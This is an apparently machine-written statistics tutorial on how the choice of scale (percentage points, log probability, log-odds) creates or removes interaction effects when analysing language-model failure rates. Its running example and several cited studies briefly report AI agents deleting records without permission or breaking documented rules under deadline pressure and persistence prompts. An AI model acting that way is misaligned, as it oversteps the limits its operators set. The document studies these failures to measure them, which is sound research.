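# How the choice of measurement scale creates or removes interaction effects in language model failure rates

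## Failure rates, factorial experiments and interaction effects

An interaction effect is the difference between the combined effect of two changes and the sum of their separate effects. If two changes to a prompt each make a language model fail more often, making both may raise the failure rate by more or less than that sum. Agricultural researchers, epidemiologists and psychologists have long used the idea, and people who test language models now use it to ask whether, say, a deadline and a long conversation make each other's effects worse. However, researchers can add effects on a failure rate as percentages, logarithms of percentages or logarithms of odds, and the same measurements may show a large interaction on one of these scales and none on another.

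Suppose a language model tidies a company's database under a written instruction never to delete a record without asking first. It usually asks, but occasionally it deletes a record without asking, and each run in which this happens counts as a failure. The failure rate is the probability that a run fails, which a researcher estimates by running the model many times and counting the failures. The researcher suspects that two conditions affect this rate: time pressure (a sentence about an urgent deadline) and a long context (many pages of earlier conversation before the current request). Statisticians call a condition that the experimenter sets a "factor". Each factor here has two levels, absent and present.

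Both suspicions are plausible. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, describe agents (models that act through software tools) giving up safety constraints to reach a goal once they can no longer reach it within the rules. As for context, *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tracked Mistral Large 3 under a rule against bullet points. Compliance fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, so the failure rate rose from 27% to 67%.

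### The two-by-two experiment

Testing time pressure and long context separately takes three sets of runs: one with neither factor, one with only time pressure, and one with only long context. A factorial experiment adds a fourth set with both. Two factors at two levels each give four combinations, or cells, each with its own failure rate. The following rates are invented, but their pattern is common.

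| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 1% | 5% |
| Time pressure | 5% | 21.5% |

Time pressure adds 4 percentage points when the context is short and 16.5 when it is long. Its main effect is the average of the two, 10.25 points, which describes neither situation well. In medicine, researchers often want the average. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, cite a review of 44 two-by-two trials with yes/no outcomes, 82% of which used the design mainly for efficiency, to test two treatments on one set of patients. This approach relies on the treatments not interacting, and Walter and Belo warn that even a small interaction can bias the averages substantially.

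To write the interaction down, let p00 be the failure rate with neither factor, p10 and p01 the rates with one factor each, and p11 the rate with both. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, start from the joint effect, p11 − p00, and subtract the two separate effects, p10 − p00 and p01 − p00. What remains is

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00.

In the example this is 21.5 − 5 − 5 + 1 = 12.5 points. It equals the effect of time pressure in a long context minus its effect in a short one (16.5 − 4). It also equals the effect of a long context under time pressure minus its effect without time pressure.

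The formula requires all four cells, and experiments that vary two things do not always include them. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents operations tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a documented rule. Prompts to keep going until the job was done raised the violation rate from 38.9% to 68.8% in three pooled models, and adding a simulated user who asked for the basis of each action lowered it to 41.7%. These results do not establish whether questioning and the persistence prompts interact, because no run had the questioning user without those prompts. Questioning may have cut violations just as much in that missing condition.

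Interaction estimates are also noisy. Each combines the sampling error of four cells, and in a two-by-two experiment with equal cells its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is twice that of a main effect. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a study of how well models follow many instructions at once, used 20 trials for each combination of model, number of instructions, format and placement. With 20 runs per cell, the 12.5-point interaction in the database example would have a standard error of nearly 12 points, so chance could easily hide it.

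McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code would put a required comment at the start of every function it wrote. The study varied the size of the instruction file, the position of the instruction in it, the number of files and the presence of a contradictory instruction. Covering every combination of levels would have taken 120 cells. McMillan ran 24 conditions, most of them with 50 runs each, and tested three two-way interactions and detected none. The chance of detecting a 15-point shift from a single factor was at least 98%, but an interaction of the same size is harder to detect, so the failure to find one is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

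A third factor, such as whether anyone reviews the model's work, doubles the number of cells to eight. It also allows a three-way interaction, which is the difference between two two-way interactions: work out the interaction of pressure and context when someone reviews the work, work it out again when nobody does, and subtract one from the other. Written out, with a third digit for the third factor, it is

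p111 − p110 − p101 − p011 + p100 + p010 + p001 − p000.

Huang's University of Chicago lecture notes, *STAT 222 Lecture 13-14 Chapter 7 General Factorial Designs*, include an example that shows how a three-way interaction differs from a collection of two-way effects. The interaction between the first two factors is (5 − 4) − (7 − 1) = −5 at one level of the third factor and (4 − 5) − (8 − 4) = −5 at the other. The three-way interaction is zero because the two-way interaction is the same at both levels, even though it is not itself zero. A four-way interaction is likewise the difference between two three-way interactions, and so on. The order of an interaction is the number of factors it involves.

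### The same four rates on three scales

The comparisons so far have subtracted percentages, which is one of several possible scales. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, define interaction as a failure of effects to add. For yes/no outcomes, effects are measured as changes in some function of the probability, and three functions matter most here.

The simplest scale is the probability of failure itself, p. The second is its natural logarithm, the log probability. Adding on this scale is the same as multiplying rates, so "no interaction" means that each factor multiplies the failure rate by the same number whether or not the other is present. The third is the log-odds, or logit, which is the logarithm of the odds. The odds are p/(1 − p), the number of failures for each success. A failure rate of 5% is 5 failures to 95 successes, or odds of 1 to 19. Adding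 log-odds is the same as multiplying odds.

| Failure rate | Log probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.605 | 0.010 | −4.595 |
| 5% | −2.996 | 0.053 | −2.944 |
| 9% | −2.408 | 0.099 | −2.314 |
| 21.5% | −1.537 | 0.274 | −1.295 |
| 25% | −1.386 | 0.333 | −1.099 |
| 50% | −0.693 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.288 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 95% | −0.051 | 19 | 2.944 |
| 99% | −0.010 | 99 | 4.595 |

When failures are rare, the two logarithmic columns nearly coincide, because almost every run succeeds and the odds of failure are almost the same as the failure rate. Berrington de González and Cox also note that when probabilities are small, effects that add in log-odds come close to multiplying the probabilities. At higher failure rates the columns diverge, because log probability flattens out as it approaches its limit of zero, while log-odds keep rising and are symmetric around 50%.

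In the database example, each factor adds 4 points to a base failure rate of 1% on the probability scale, so without an interaction the combination should fail 9% of the time. It fails 21.5% of the time, so the interaction is 12.5 points. On the log scale, each factor multiplies the failure rate by five, so without an interaction the combination should fail 25% of the time. The observed 21.5% is a little lower, so the interaction is slightly negative, about −0.15. On the log-odds scale, each factor multiplies the odds of failure by 5.21, from 1/99 to 1/19. Multiplying by 5.21 again gives odds of 0.274, which is the observed failure rate of 21.5%, so the interaction is zero.

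| Scale | Rate with both factors if effects add | Interaction at the observed 21.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 9% | +12.5 points |
| Log failure probability | 25% | −0.15 |
| Log-odds | 21.5% | 0 |

Three analysts could therefore draw different conclusions from the same four numbers without making an arithmetic mistake. One could report that time pressure and long context amplify each other, another that they slightly dampen each other, and a third that they act independently. More runs would not resolve this disagreement. As Grossmann (2025) points out in *The Problem with Interactions*, a large enough sample turns a null effect under one model into a real effect under another.

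The pattern also appears in real data. VanderWeele and Knol use an old study of lung cancer in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither asbestos exposure nor a smoking habit, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The interaction is positive on the additive scale, at about 3 percentage points, but negative on the multiplicative scale, where the risk ratio for both exposures together is 0.78 times the product of the separate risk ratios. The corresponding figure for odds ratios is 0.80. VanderWeele and Knol also point out that if two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales, so saying that an interaction exists on some scale adds little beyond saying that both factors have an effect.

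The size of a single effect also depends on the scale. Lee and colleagues found that, across all four of their models, the persistence prompts raised violations from 56 of 192 runs to 112 of 192. That is a rise of 29.2 percentage points, a doubling of the rate, or a 3.4-fold increase in the odds. These measures suggest effects of different strength, but all show an increase. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) note in *Issues With Interactions* that a change of scale can alter the sign of an interaction as well as its size. Some interactions, however, remain under every change of scale that keeps the rates in the same order.

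### Recoding outcomes and transforming rates

Scoring failures and successes with two different numbers other than 1 and 0 only rescales the interaction. If a success scores a and a failure scores b, the average score in a cell with failure rate p is a + (b − a)p. The interaction formula adds two of the four cell averages and subtracts the other two, so the a's cancel and the result is the interaction under 0/1 scoring multiplied by (b − a).

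If a success scores 3 and a failure scores 10, the four cells of the database example average 3.07, 3.35, 3.35 and 4.505. The interaction is 0.875, which is seven times the interaction of 0.125 in the failure rates. An interaction of zero stays at zero under any such scoring. Giving the higher score to successes, as a study does when it reports accuracy, reverses the sign of every effect, including the interaction. Squaring or exponentiating the individual scores is also just a recoding, because it replaces the two possible values with two others.

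Transforming the rates is different because it comes after the averaging, when a cell can have any value between 0 and 1. A curved function stretches some parts of that range more than others, and this unequal stretching creates and removes interactions. For example, the steps from 1% to 5% and from 5% to 21.5% both have length 1.65 on the logit scale, but in percentage points the second step is about four times as long as the first.

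### What tests of single factors can predict

The choice of scale matters in practice because nobody can test every combination of factors. Ten factors with two levels each make 1,024 cells. If their effects add on a known scale, a tester can measure 11 cells, one with no factor present and one for each factor alone, and predict the rest. In the database example, the failure rate predicted for the fourth cell from the other three is 9%, 21.5% or 25%, depending on the scale on which the tester assumes the effects add. That difference could change a decision, since a developer who would accept a rate of 9% might well not accept 25%.

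The scales can also disagree by less than this. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) includes a preliminary experiment that changed one factor at a time from a baseline in which the model Qwen3-235B misbehaved in 79.7% of cases. Lowering the stakes reduced the rate to 68.4%, and leaving the goal implicit reduced it to 61.7%. For both changes together, adding percentage points predicts 50.4%, adding log-odds 47.0% and adding log probabilities 53.0%, a range of six points. The scales roughly agree in this middle region, where the log-odds curve is nearly straight. They diverge when the single-factor rates are near zero and the combined rate is not, which is the case that matters for a model whose failures look rare in testing.

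The analysis so far assumes that each factor has an effect on its own. Some failures may need several conditions at once, in which case testing each factor alone gives the baseline failure rate. With no individual effects to add, every scale predicts the baseline rate for the full combination, which is too low.

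## What "no interaction" means on each scale

When each factor has an effect of its own, the scales predict different rates for the combination, because each corresponds to a different account of how failures come about. A rule that gives the joint failure rate to expect if the factors do not interact is called a null model. If g is the function that turns a rate into a given scale, the rule is

g(p11) = g(p10) + g(p01) − g(p00).

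Pharmacologists have argued over null models for pairs of drugs for nearly a century, and the choice often determines the result. In *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing*, Asiaee, Long and colleagues (2026) scored 391,652 drug-pair experiments with four common null models. In 21–34% of the experiments, depending on which two models they compared, the drugs strengthened each other under one model and weakened each other under the other.

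### Added probabilities

On the probability scale, the predicted joint rate is p10 + p01 − p00. In the database example, where the failure rate is 1% with neither factor and 5% with either one alone, that gives 9%.

Suppose each of 100 runs keeps the same random draws in every cell, so that only the conditions change. One run fails whatever the conditions. Time pressure makes four more fail, and a long context makes a different four fail. With both factors, 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 runs fail. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) shows that when factors only ever cause the outcome and never prevent it, the effects add up like this if there are no cases that each factor would cause on its own and no cases that need both. Runs that would fail under either factor alone pull the joint rate below 9%, because the sum counts them twice, while runs that fail only under both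 factors push it above 9%.

These two departures can cancel. Pearce and Greenland give the example of two people, one of whom falls ill if exposed to either factor, while the other falls ill only if exposed to both. Each factor alone makes one of the two ill and the combination makes both ill, so the effects add exactly. The same rates would arise if each factor harmed a different person. So although separate sets of failures would produce a joint rate of exactly 9%, observing that rate doesn't establish that the sets are separate.

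### Multiplied success probabilities

It would be odd if two unrelated influences never struck the same run. Suppose instead that each factor is a separate chance of failing, and that a run succeeds only if it escapes all of them. Success probabilities then multiply:

1 − p11 = (1 − p10)(1 − p01) / (1 − p00).

The division is needed because both single-factor cells already include the background chance of failing. In the example, 99% of runs avoid a background failure, and time pressure makes 4 of every 99 of those runs fail, a probability of 4.04%. A long context has the same probability of causing a failure. The chance that a run avoids all three causes of failure is 0.99 × 0.9596 × 0.9596 = 0.912, so the predicted failure rate is 8.8%.

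Computer scientists call this model a noisy-OR. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) defines it as a model in which each cause has some probability of producing the effect by itself, and that probability does not depend on which other causes are present. The background rate is the "leak", which *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) describes as the probability of the effect when every cause in the model is absent. The model is appealing because it needs few parameters. Ten two-level factors require ten trigger probabilities and a leak instead of 1,024 separate rates.

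In pharmacology this rule is called Bliss independence, after Chester Bliss, who proposed it in 1939. If one drug leaves a fraction of cells alive and a second drug acts only on the survivors, the surviving fractions multiply. *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* (Demidenko and Miller, 2019) adds a control group to allow for cells that die anyway, which gives the formula above. The paper also applies Bliss's rule to water fleas exposed to nickel and copper salts. About 17% more of the animals would have survived if the two poisons had acted independently, but with three or four repeats per group the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

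The expected combined rate also depends on how much the separate chances overlap. Bliss's fuller formula, as *Drug Combinations* gives it, includes a correlation between susceptibility to one drug and susceptibility to the other. With no correlation, the successes multiply. With a perfect correlation, the weaker drug harms only those the stronger one would have harmed anyway, so the combination does no more than the stronger drug alone. In the database example, complete overlap gives 5%, chance overlap 8.8% and no overlap 9%, so no degree of overlap gives a rate near the example's 21.5%.

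*The many dimensions of combination therapy* (Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker, 2024) points out that Bliss meant his rule for drugs with different toxic actions. It goes wrong for influences that work in the same way. *Analysis of drug combinations* includes a simulated drug that has an effect of 25% at a dose of 4 and 91% at a dose of 8. Bliss's rule gives only about 43% for two doses of 4 combined, so by that standard the drug is strongly synergistic with itself. Two sentences about an urgent deadline, tested as separate factors, might well behave like a double dose of one drug.

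The rule also applies to failures that can happen at any moment during a long task. If each factor adds a fixed amount to the failure rate among runs that have not yet failed, the logarithm of the probability of completing the task without failure is a sum of separate contributions. Pearce and Greenland mention additive rates as another model of independent action.

### Multiplied failure probabilities

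On the scale of log failure probability the predicted joint rate is p10 × p01 / p00, or 25% in the example.

The factors' effects multiply when a failure requires several independent stages and each factor acts on a different one. Suppose the model deletes a record without asking only if it loses track of the rule and also concludes that the deletion can't wait. Each has a 10% chance, so the failure rate is 1%. A long context raises the chance of losing track to 50%, and time pressure raises the chance of the hasty conclusion to 50%. Either factor alone raises the failure rate to 5%, and the two together raise it to 25%.

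The stages must be separate, so that time pressure doesn't change the chance of losing track, and a long context doesn't change how often runs that have lost track delete the record. The psychologist Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, builds a general method on this idea. He looks for factors that each change only one part of a mental process, then asks whether the parts add or multiply in the measured outcome. His examples of multiplication include the rate at which rats respond. He stresses that the combination rule usually has to be tested together with the assumption that the parts are separate. So if the joint rate in the database example isn't 25%, either a factor affects both stages or the failure doesn't work by stages.

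Failure rates also multiply when a factor prevents failures. If a reviewer stops 80% of unauthorised deletions regardless of what led to them, review multiplies the failure rate by 0.2 in every cell. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) derives the corresponding result for medical treatments. A treatment that blocks an illness in a fixed share of people multiplies the risk of illness by a constant, while one that causes an illness in a fixed share of people multiplies the probability of staying well by a constant, as in the noisy-OR. Both results assume that the treatment never has the opposite effect on anyone and that susceptibility to it is unrelated to background risk. The paper acknowledges that these assumptions are strong.

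Multiplying failure rates can give predictions outside the range from 0 to 1, as Huitfeldt (2022) notes in *Mindel C. Sheps*. A third factor that also raises the rate from 1% to 5% would bring the prediction to 125%. No three-stage process could produce those single-factor rates, because a factor can multiply the chance of its stage by five only if that chance starts at 20% or less. Three such stages give a baseline of at most 0.8%, below the 1% in this example.

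### Added log-odds

On the log-odds scale the odds multiply:

odds11 = odds10 × odds01 / odds00.

In the database example this gives 21.5%, the rate in the fourth cell.

In this null model, the factors add to a latent (unobserved) propensity to fail. A run fails if its propensity plus random noise crosses a threshold. If the noise follows the logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal), each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of failure.

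Under this model, one of the 100 runs with fixed random draws is already over the threshold. About four more are within one push of it, and they are the same four for time pressure as for a long context because the two pushes are equally strong. Another 16.5 or so are between one and two pushes away, so they fail only when both factors are present. Adding probabilities rules out both the runs that either factor alone would tip over the threshold and the runs that need the two together. Under this model, these runs make up nearly all the failures in the joint cell, and the interaction is still zero.

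The same process appears in psychology, where people are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before. Measured by the percentage of "true" answers, this effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements than for very plausible or very implausible ones, which looks like an interaction between repetition and plausibility. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, examined an earlier simulation in which repetition added the same amount to the hidden plausibility of every statement, and people answered "true" when a noisy version of that value passed a cut-off. They fitted a formal version to data from two experiments and concluded that a constant hidden effect could account for the pattern.

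Their model assumes normal rather than logistic noise, which makes it a probit model. Probit and logit curves are so similar in the middle that analysts often treat the choice as a matter of preference, but it matters more in the tails. For the database example, adding effects on the probit scale predicts a joint rate of 16.8%, almost five points below the logit prediction. Nobody observes the noise, so there is rarely a direct reason to prefer one shape. Asiaee and colleagues, whose method adds log-odds, recommend repeating an analysis under a second transformation when the right scale is uncertain.

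The table lists the four predictions and extends each to a third factor that also raises the failure rate from 1% to 5% on its own.

| Effects add in | Process | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Each factor makes a separate set of runs fail | 9% | 13% |
| Log success probability | Each factor is a separate chance of failing | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Log failure probability | Each factor acts on a different necessary stage | 25% | 125% (impossible) |
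| Log-odds | Each factor pushes a latent propensity | 21.5% | 58.8% |

### Counting successes instead of failures

Some studies report failure rates and others report accuracy. On the probability scale, this choice only reverses the sign of an interaction. The same is true on the log-odds scale, because the odds of success are the reciprocal of the odds of failure, and taking the reciprocal of a number reverses the sign of its logarithm.

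"The log scale" can mean two different scales, because the logarithm of the success probability, 1 − p, is not the logarithm of the failure probability, p, with its sign reversed. In the database example, with a joint failure rate of 21.5%, the interaction is −0.15 on both scales. In log failure probability, this means fewer failures than the 25% predicted. In log success probability, it means fewer successes than the 91.2% predicted, and so more failures. An analyst who takes logarithms of the failure rate will therefore report that time pressure and long context dampen each other, while one who takes logarithms of accuracy will report that they amplify each other.

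The two figures match because the interaction in log-odds is zero in this example. Log-odds are the log failure probability minus the log success probability, so the interaction in log-odds is the interaction in log failure probability minus the interaction in log success probability.

Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, give an example in which an exposure raises a risk from 70% to 90% in men and from 20% to 30% in women. The risk grows by a factor of 1.29 in men and 1.50 in women, so the exposure seems to matter more for women. But the probability of escaping the outcome falls from 30% to 10% in men and only from 80% to 70% in women, so by the ratio of these probabilities the exposure seems to matter more for men. The risk difference and the odds ratio both show the larger effect in men, whether one counts the outcome or its absence. Shannin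 and Brumback calculate that if all four risks are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the risk ratio and the ratio of escape probabilities conflict one time in six. They also prove that when these two ratios agree on the direction of an interaction, the risk difference and the odds ratio agree with them. Real failure rates are not random draws, so one in six is only a rough guide to how often the ratios conflict in practice.

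### Why the scales pair up when failures are rare

When failures are rare, the four null models form two pairs that nearly coincide. Log-odds pairs with log failure probability, and log success probability pairs with plain probability. The second pair nearly coincides because the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small, so the two scales are almost the same with the sign reversed.

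Dividing the three known failure rates in the database example by ten gives 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. At these rates, the four scales' predictions for the fourth rate form two close pairs. Adding probabilities or multiplying success rates predicts 0.90%, while multiplying failure rates predicts 2.50% and adding log-odds predicts 2.46%.

Additive and multiplicative predictions differ even when failures are very rare. If each of two factors multiplies a small baseline failure rate by k, adding their effects predicts a combined rate of 2k − 1 times the baseline, while multiplying them predicts k² times the baseline. For k = 5, these are 9 and 25 times the baseline, and the gap widens as k increases. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a lung cancer study in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7 and asbestos by 10.2. For people exposed to both, adding the effects predicts 30.9 times the baseline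 risk, and multiplying them predicts 221.3 times. The study found 43.1 times the baseline risk, which was significantly below the multiplicative prediction but not significantly above the additive one.

Log-odds and log failure probability agree only when the joint rate and the single-factor rates are all low. In the original example, no single-factor rate exceeds 5%, but the joint predictions still differ substantially, at 25% and 21.5%.

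### The interaction coefficient in a logistic regression

In practice many researchers never compare the four cells by hand. They fit a logistic regression, which adds effects in log-odds:

log-odds of failure = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + β12x1x2.

Here x1 and x2 are 1 when a factor is present and 0 when it is absent. The software prints an estimate of β12, the interaction coefficient, with a significance test. Ai and Norton (2003) pointed out in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* that this coefficient is not the interaction in probabilities, that it can have the opposite sign, and that the printed test applies only to the coefficient.

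If the joint failure rate in the database example were 15% instead of 21.5%, the interaction would be positive in percentage points but negative in log odds. In percentage points it is 15 − 5 − 5 + 1 = +6, since time pressure adds 4 points in a short context and 10 in a long one. But time pressure multiplies the odds of failure by 5.2 in a short context and by only 3.4 in a long one, so the coefficient β12 is the logarithm of 3.4/5.2, about −0.44. Despite the minus sign, the two factors together add more failures than the sum of what each adds alone.

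The reason lies in the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. For factors that vary continuously, Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, write the interaction in probabilities as

β12 f(u) + (β1 + β12x2)(β2 + β12x1) f′(u),

where u is the log-odds, f is the slope of the curve and f′ is the rate at which that slope changes. Setting β12 to zero leaves β1β2 f′(u), which is generally not zero. If both factors raise the failure rate, this remainder is positive below 50%, where the curve is getting steeper, and negative above 50%, where it is flattening out. The original database example is a case of this with two-level factors: β12 is zero and the interaction in probabilities is 12.5 points.

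The mistake was widespread. Norton and colleagues report that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none of the articles interpreted the coefficient correctly. Mize, in *Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, later found that 50 of 53 articles in the *American Sociological Review* had judged significance from the coefficient alone. These are mistakes only if the researchers meant to describe probabilities. The coefficient and its test are appropriate for questions about log-odds.

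Later replies mostly concern what to do instead. Ai and Norton recommend calculating the interaction in probabilities, with its own standard error. Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, doubts that such tests are informative and suggests examining the effects without them. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd, in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, distinguish the scale on which an analyst fits a model from the scale the analyst cares about. They also describe Puhani's argument that, in before-and-after comparisons between a treated group and a control group, the treatment effect is the gap between the treated group's outcome and the outcome the model would predict with β12 set to zero. That effect has the same sign as β12. In the altered database example, the joint rate of 15% is 6.5 points below the 21.5% predicted by this null model, although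 it is 6 points above the prediction of the other null model.

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, calls the part of an interaction that comes from the curve "mechanical" and the part that β12 measures "conceptual", meaning that the variables really influence each other. In his example β12 is +0.25, yet at high values of one variable the interaction in probabilities is −0.08 because the curve flattens. He would use probabilities to predict an outcome and the coefficient to study what the outcome stands for. The distinction is useful, but it assumes that influences combine by adding log-odds. If time pressure and long context were two independent chances of failing, the joint rate would be 8.8% and β12 would be about −1.04, so a logistic regression would show a large "conceptual" interaction between two factors that don't influence each other.

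## How ceilings, floors, rounding and averaging create or hide interactions

A failure rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a fixed change in log-odds moves the rate less as it nears either limit. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a 50% failure rate by 23 points, to 73%, but raises a 95% rate by only 3 points, to 98%. Political scientists call this compression. It creates interactions in percentage points between factors whose effects add in log-odds, and it can also shrink real differences until they are too small for a test to detect.

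### Compression and the 50% mark

The size of the interaction follows from the slope of the logit curve. Suppose two factors add b1 and b2 to the log-odds of failure. At a failure rate of p the curve has a slope of p(1 − p), so a small b1 raises the rate by about b1p(1 − p). The second factor moves the starting point along the curve by b2, and the slope itself changes by p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) for each unit of log-odds, an expression that Norton and colleagues use for the logit model. The first factor's effect therefore changes by about

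b1 · b2 · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

and that change is the interaction in probability.

The interaction changes sign at 50% because the last bracket does, and it is largest near 21% and 79%. The formula is most accurate when p is midway, in log-odds, between the cell with neither factor and the cell with both. In the database example, that midpoint is 5% and each factor adds 1.65 to the log-odds, so the formula gives an interaction of 11.6 points, compared with the true figure of 12.5. The next table compares the formula with the exact interaction for two factors that add one unit each.

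| Neither factor | Either factor alone | Both factors | Exact interaction (points) | Formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 5% | 12.5% | +4.4 | +4.3 |
| 8.4% | 20% | 40.5% | +8.9 | +9.6 |
| 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 59.5% | 80% | 91.6% | −8.9 | −9.6 |
| 87.5% | 95% | 98.1% | −4.4 | −4.3 |

A team that tests the same two conditions on a strong model and a weak one could report that the conditions amplify each other in the strong model and dampen each other in the weak one, even though their underlying effects on both models are the same.

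Analysts can also find compression that isn't in the data, because a logistic regression without an interaction term builds it into its predictions. In *Compression and Conditional Effects*, Rainey (2015) rejects earlier advice that researchers can omit the term if they expect an interaction from compression alone. His simulations show that omitting it biases researchers, sometimes heavily, toward finding an interaction. For example, rates of 1%, 5%, 5% and 9% in a two-by-two comparison have no interaction in percentage points. A logistic regression without the term, fitted to equal numbers of runs at those rates, gives 1.8%, 4.2%, 4.2% and 9.8%, which is an interaction of 3.1 points. With the term, the model reproduces the four rates.

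Compression near a limit can also hide effects. Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, recount a dispute in psychology over whether words about cleanliness make people judge moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no effect, but the original finding was defended on the grounds that many participants had given the maximum rating. Critics then analysed the ratings in about six ways and agreed only that the standard tests are problematic near a ceiling. In the paper's simulations of two-by-two designs, ceilings and floors prevented tests from detecting main effects and interactions. Transforming the data first generally helped if the transformation matched the limits, with the logarithm used for outcomes with only a lower limit and the logit for outcomes with two.

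Their formal account of a ceiling borrows from the physics of velocity. Nothing exceeds the speed of light, so two speeds of half the speed of light combine to 0.8 of it, not the full speed of light. Physicists map the speeds onto an unlimited scale, add them there and map the result back, rather than concluding that the two speeds interfere with each other. That scale is log-odds in another form. If 0% stands for the speed of light in one direction and 100% for the speed of light in the other, half the speed of light in the second direction is 75%, or odds of 3. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the two speeds combine to odds of 9, or 90%, which is 0.8 of the speed of light.

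Repeating an analysis on only the cells far from any limit can show whether a ceiling or floor fully explains an effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had language models grade answers from 0 to 5 and found that most gave lower grades when the prompt mentioned a low earlier score. Since many grades were close to 5, they had more room to fall than to rise. The paper therefore examined the 60 combinations of model and task with an average baseline grade between 3.0 and 4.5. Grades fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23, so the ceiling could not be the whole explanation. The same check works for an interaction if the experiment has enough cells in the middle of the range.

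### Cells with no failures

At a failure rate of 0% the odds are zero, and zero has no logarithm. Suppose a tester runs each cell of the database experiment 50 times and counts 0 failures with neither factor, 3 with either factor alone and 11 with both. In percentage points the interaction is 22 − 6 − 6 + 0 = 10. In log-odds it is undefined, and fitting a logistic regression with an interaction term will either produce enormous coefficients and standard errors or stop with a warning.

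The usual fix is to add a small constant to the number of failures and the number of successes in every cell. Adding a half is common, and adding one is equivalent to using a Bayesian prior under which all failure rates are equally likely. The interaction estimated here depends on which constant is added.

| Added to each count | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.63 |
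| 1 | −0.17 |
| 2 | +0.16 |

Fifty runs without a failure are too few to show which constant is right, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to 5.8%. If the other three rates are as observed, a true baseline of 0.1% makes the log-odds interaction −2.7 and a true baseline of 5.8% makes it +1.5. The same uncertainty matters much less in percentage points, where the interaction stays between 10 and 16. Estimating the log-odds interaction takes far more runs in the baseline cell than in the others, because telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 1% takes hundreds of runs. Fifty runs without a failure also don't show that the failure occurs only when at least one of the two factors is present.

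### Guessing floors

Multiple-choice tests have an accuracy floor above zero. A model that knows nothing and guesses evenly among four options is right 25% of the time, so its highest expected failure rate is 75%. The plain logit is the wrong link function for these tests because its limits are 0% and 100%.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 88% of the questions and guesses the rest, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Each of two distractions lowers the log-odds of knowing an answer by 2, so the model knows 50% of the answers with one distraction and 12% with both. After guessing, its failure rate is 8.9% with no distractions, 37.5% with either one and 66.1% with both. The interaction in the log-odds of failure is −0.63. The distractions appear to dampen each other only because lucky guesses lower the log-odds of failure most when both are present.

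The remedy is to rescale before taking logarithms. For a scale with a non-zero minimum, Šimkovic and colleagues subtract the minimum and divide by the difference between the maximum and minimum. For a four-option test this is (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75, which recovers the 88%, 50%, 50% and 12% and an interaction of zero. However, a cell that scores 24% by bad luck then has a negative value and no log-odds, which is the same problem that empty cells cause.

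The correction also assumes that models guess evenly among the options. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two variants of Mistral 7B on 250 questions about humorous edits to names. Their totals differed by only four correct answers, but one variant did about 30 points better where the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better where it was C. If the cause is a bias toward certain letters, each question has its own floor, which depends on which letter is correct.

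### Simulated false interactions

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, measured how often an ordinary analysis yields an interaction that they had not built into the simulated data. They drew two unrelated, normally distributed predictors and used the logit curve to turn their sum into yes/no outcomes, with no interaction in log-odds. They then tested for an interaction with logistic regression and with a linear model, which treats the outcomes as the ordinary numbers 0 and 1. Datasets had between 250 and 1,000 cases, and every setting had 10,000 datasets. In the main setting, a one-standard-deviation increase in either predictor added one unit of log-odds.

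When a case with average predictors had a 50% chance of the outcome, the linear model was unbiased and produced false positives at about the intended rate of 5%. When that chance was 88%, the linear model's interaction estimates were heavily biased, and larger samples produced more false positives because they shrank the standard error but not the bias. The false coefficient in this setting works out at about −0.05, which is roughly two standard errors with 250 cases and more than four with 1,000. Logistic regression's false positive rate stayed at 5% throughout. Weaker predictors, which added 0.25 and 0.75 units, led to fewer false positives in small samples.

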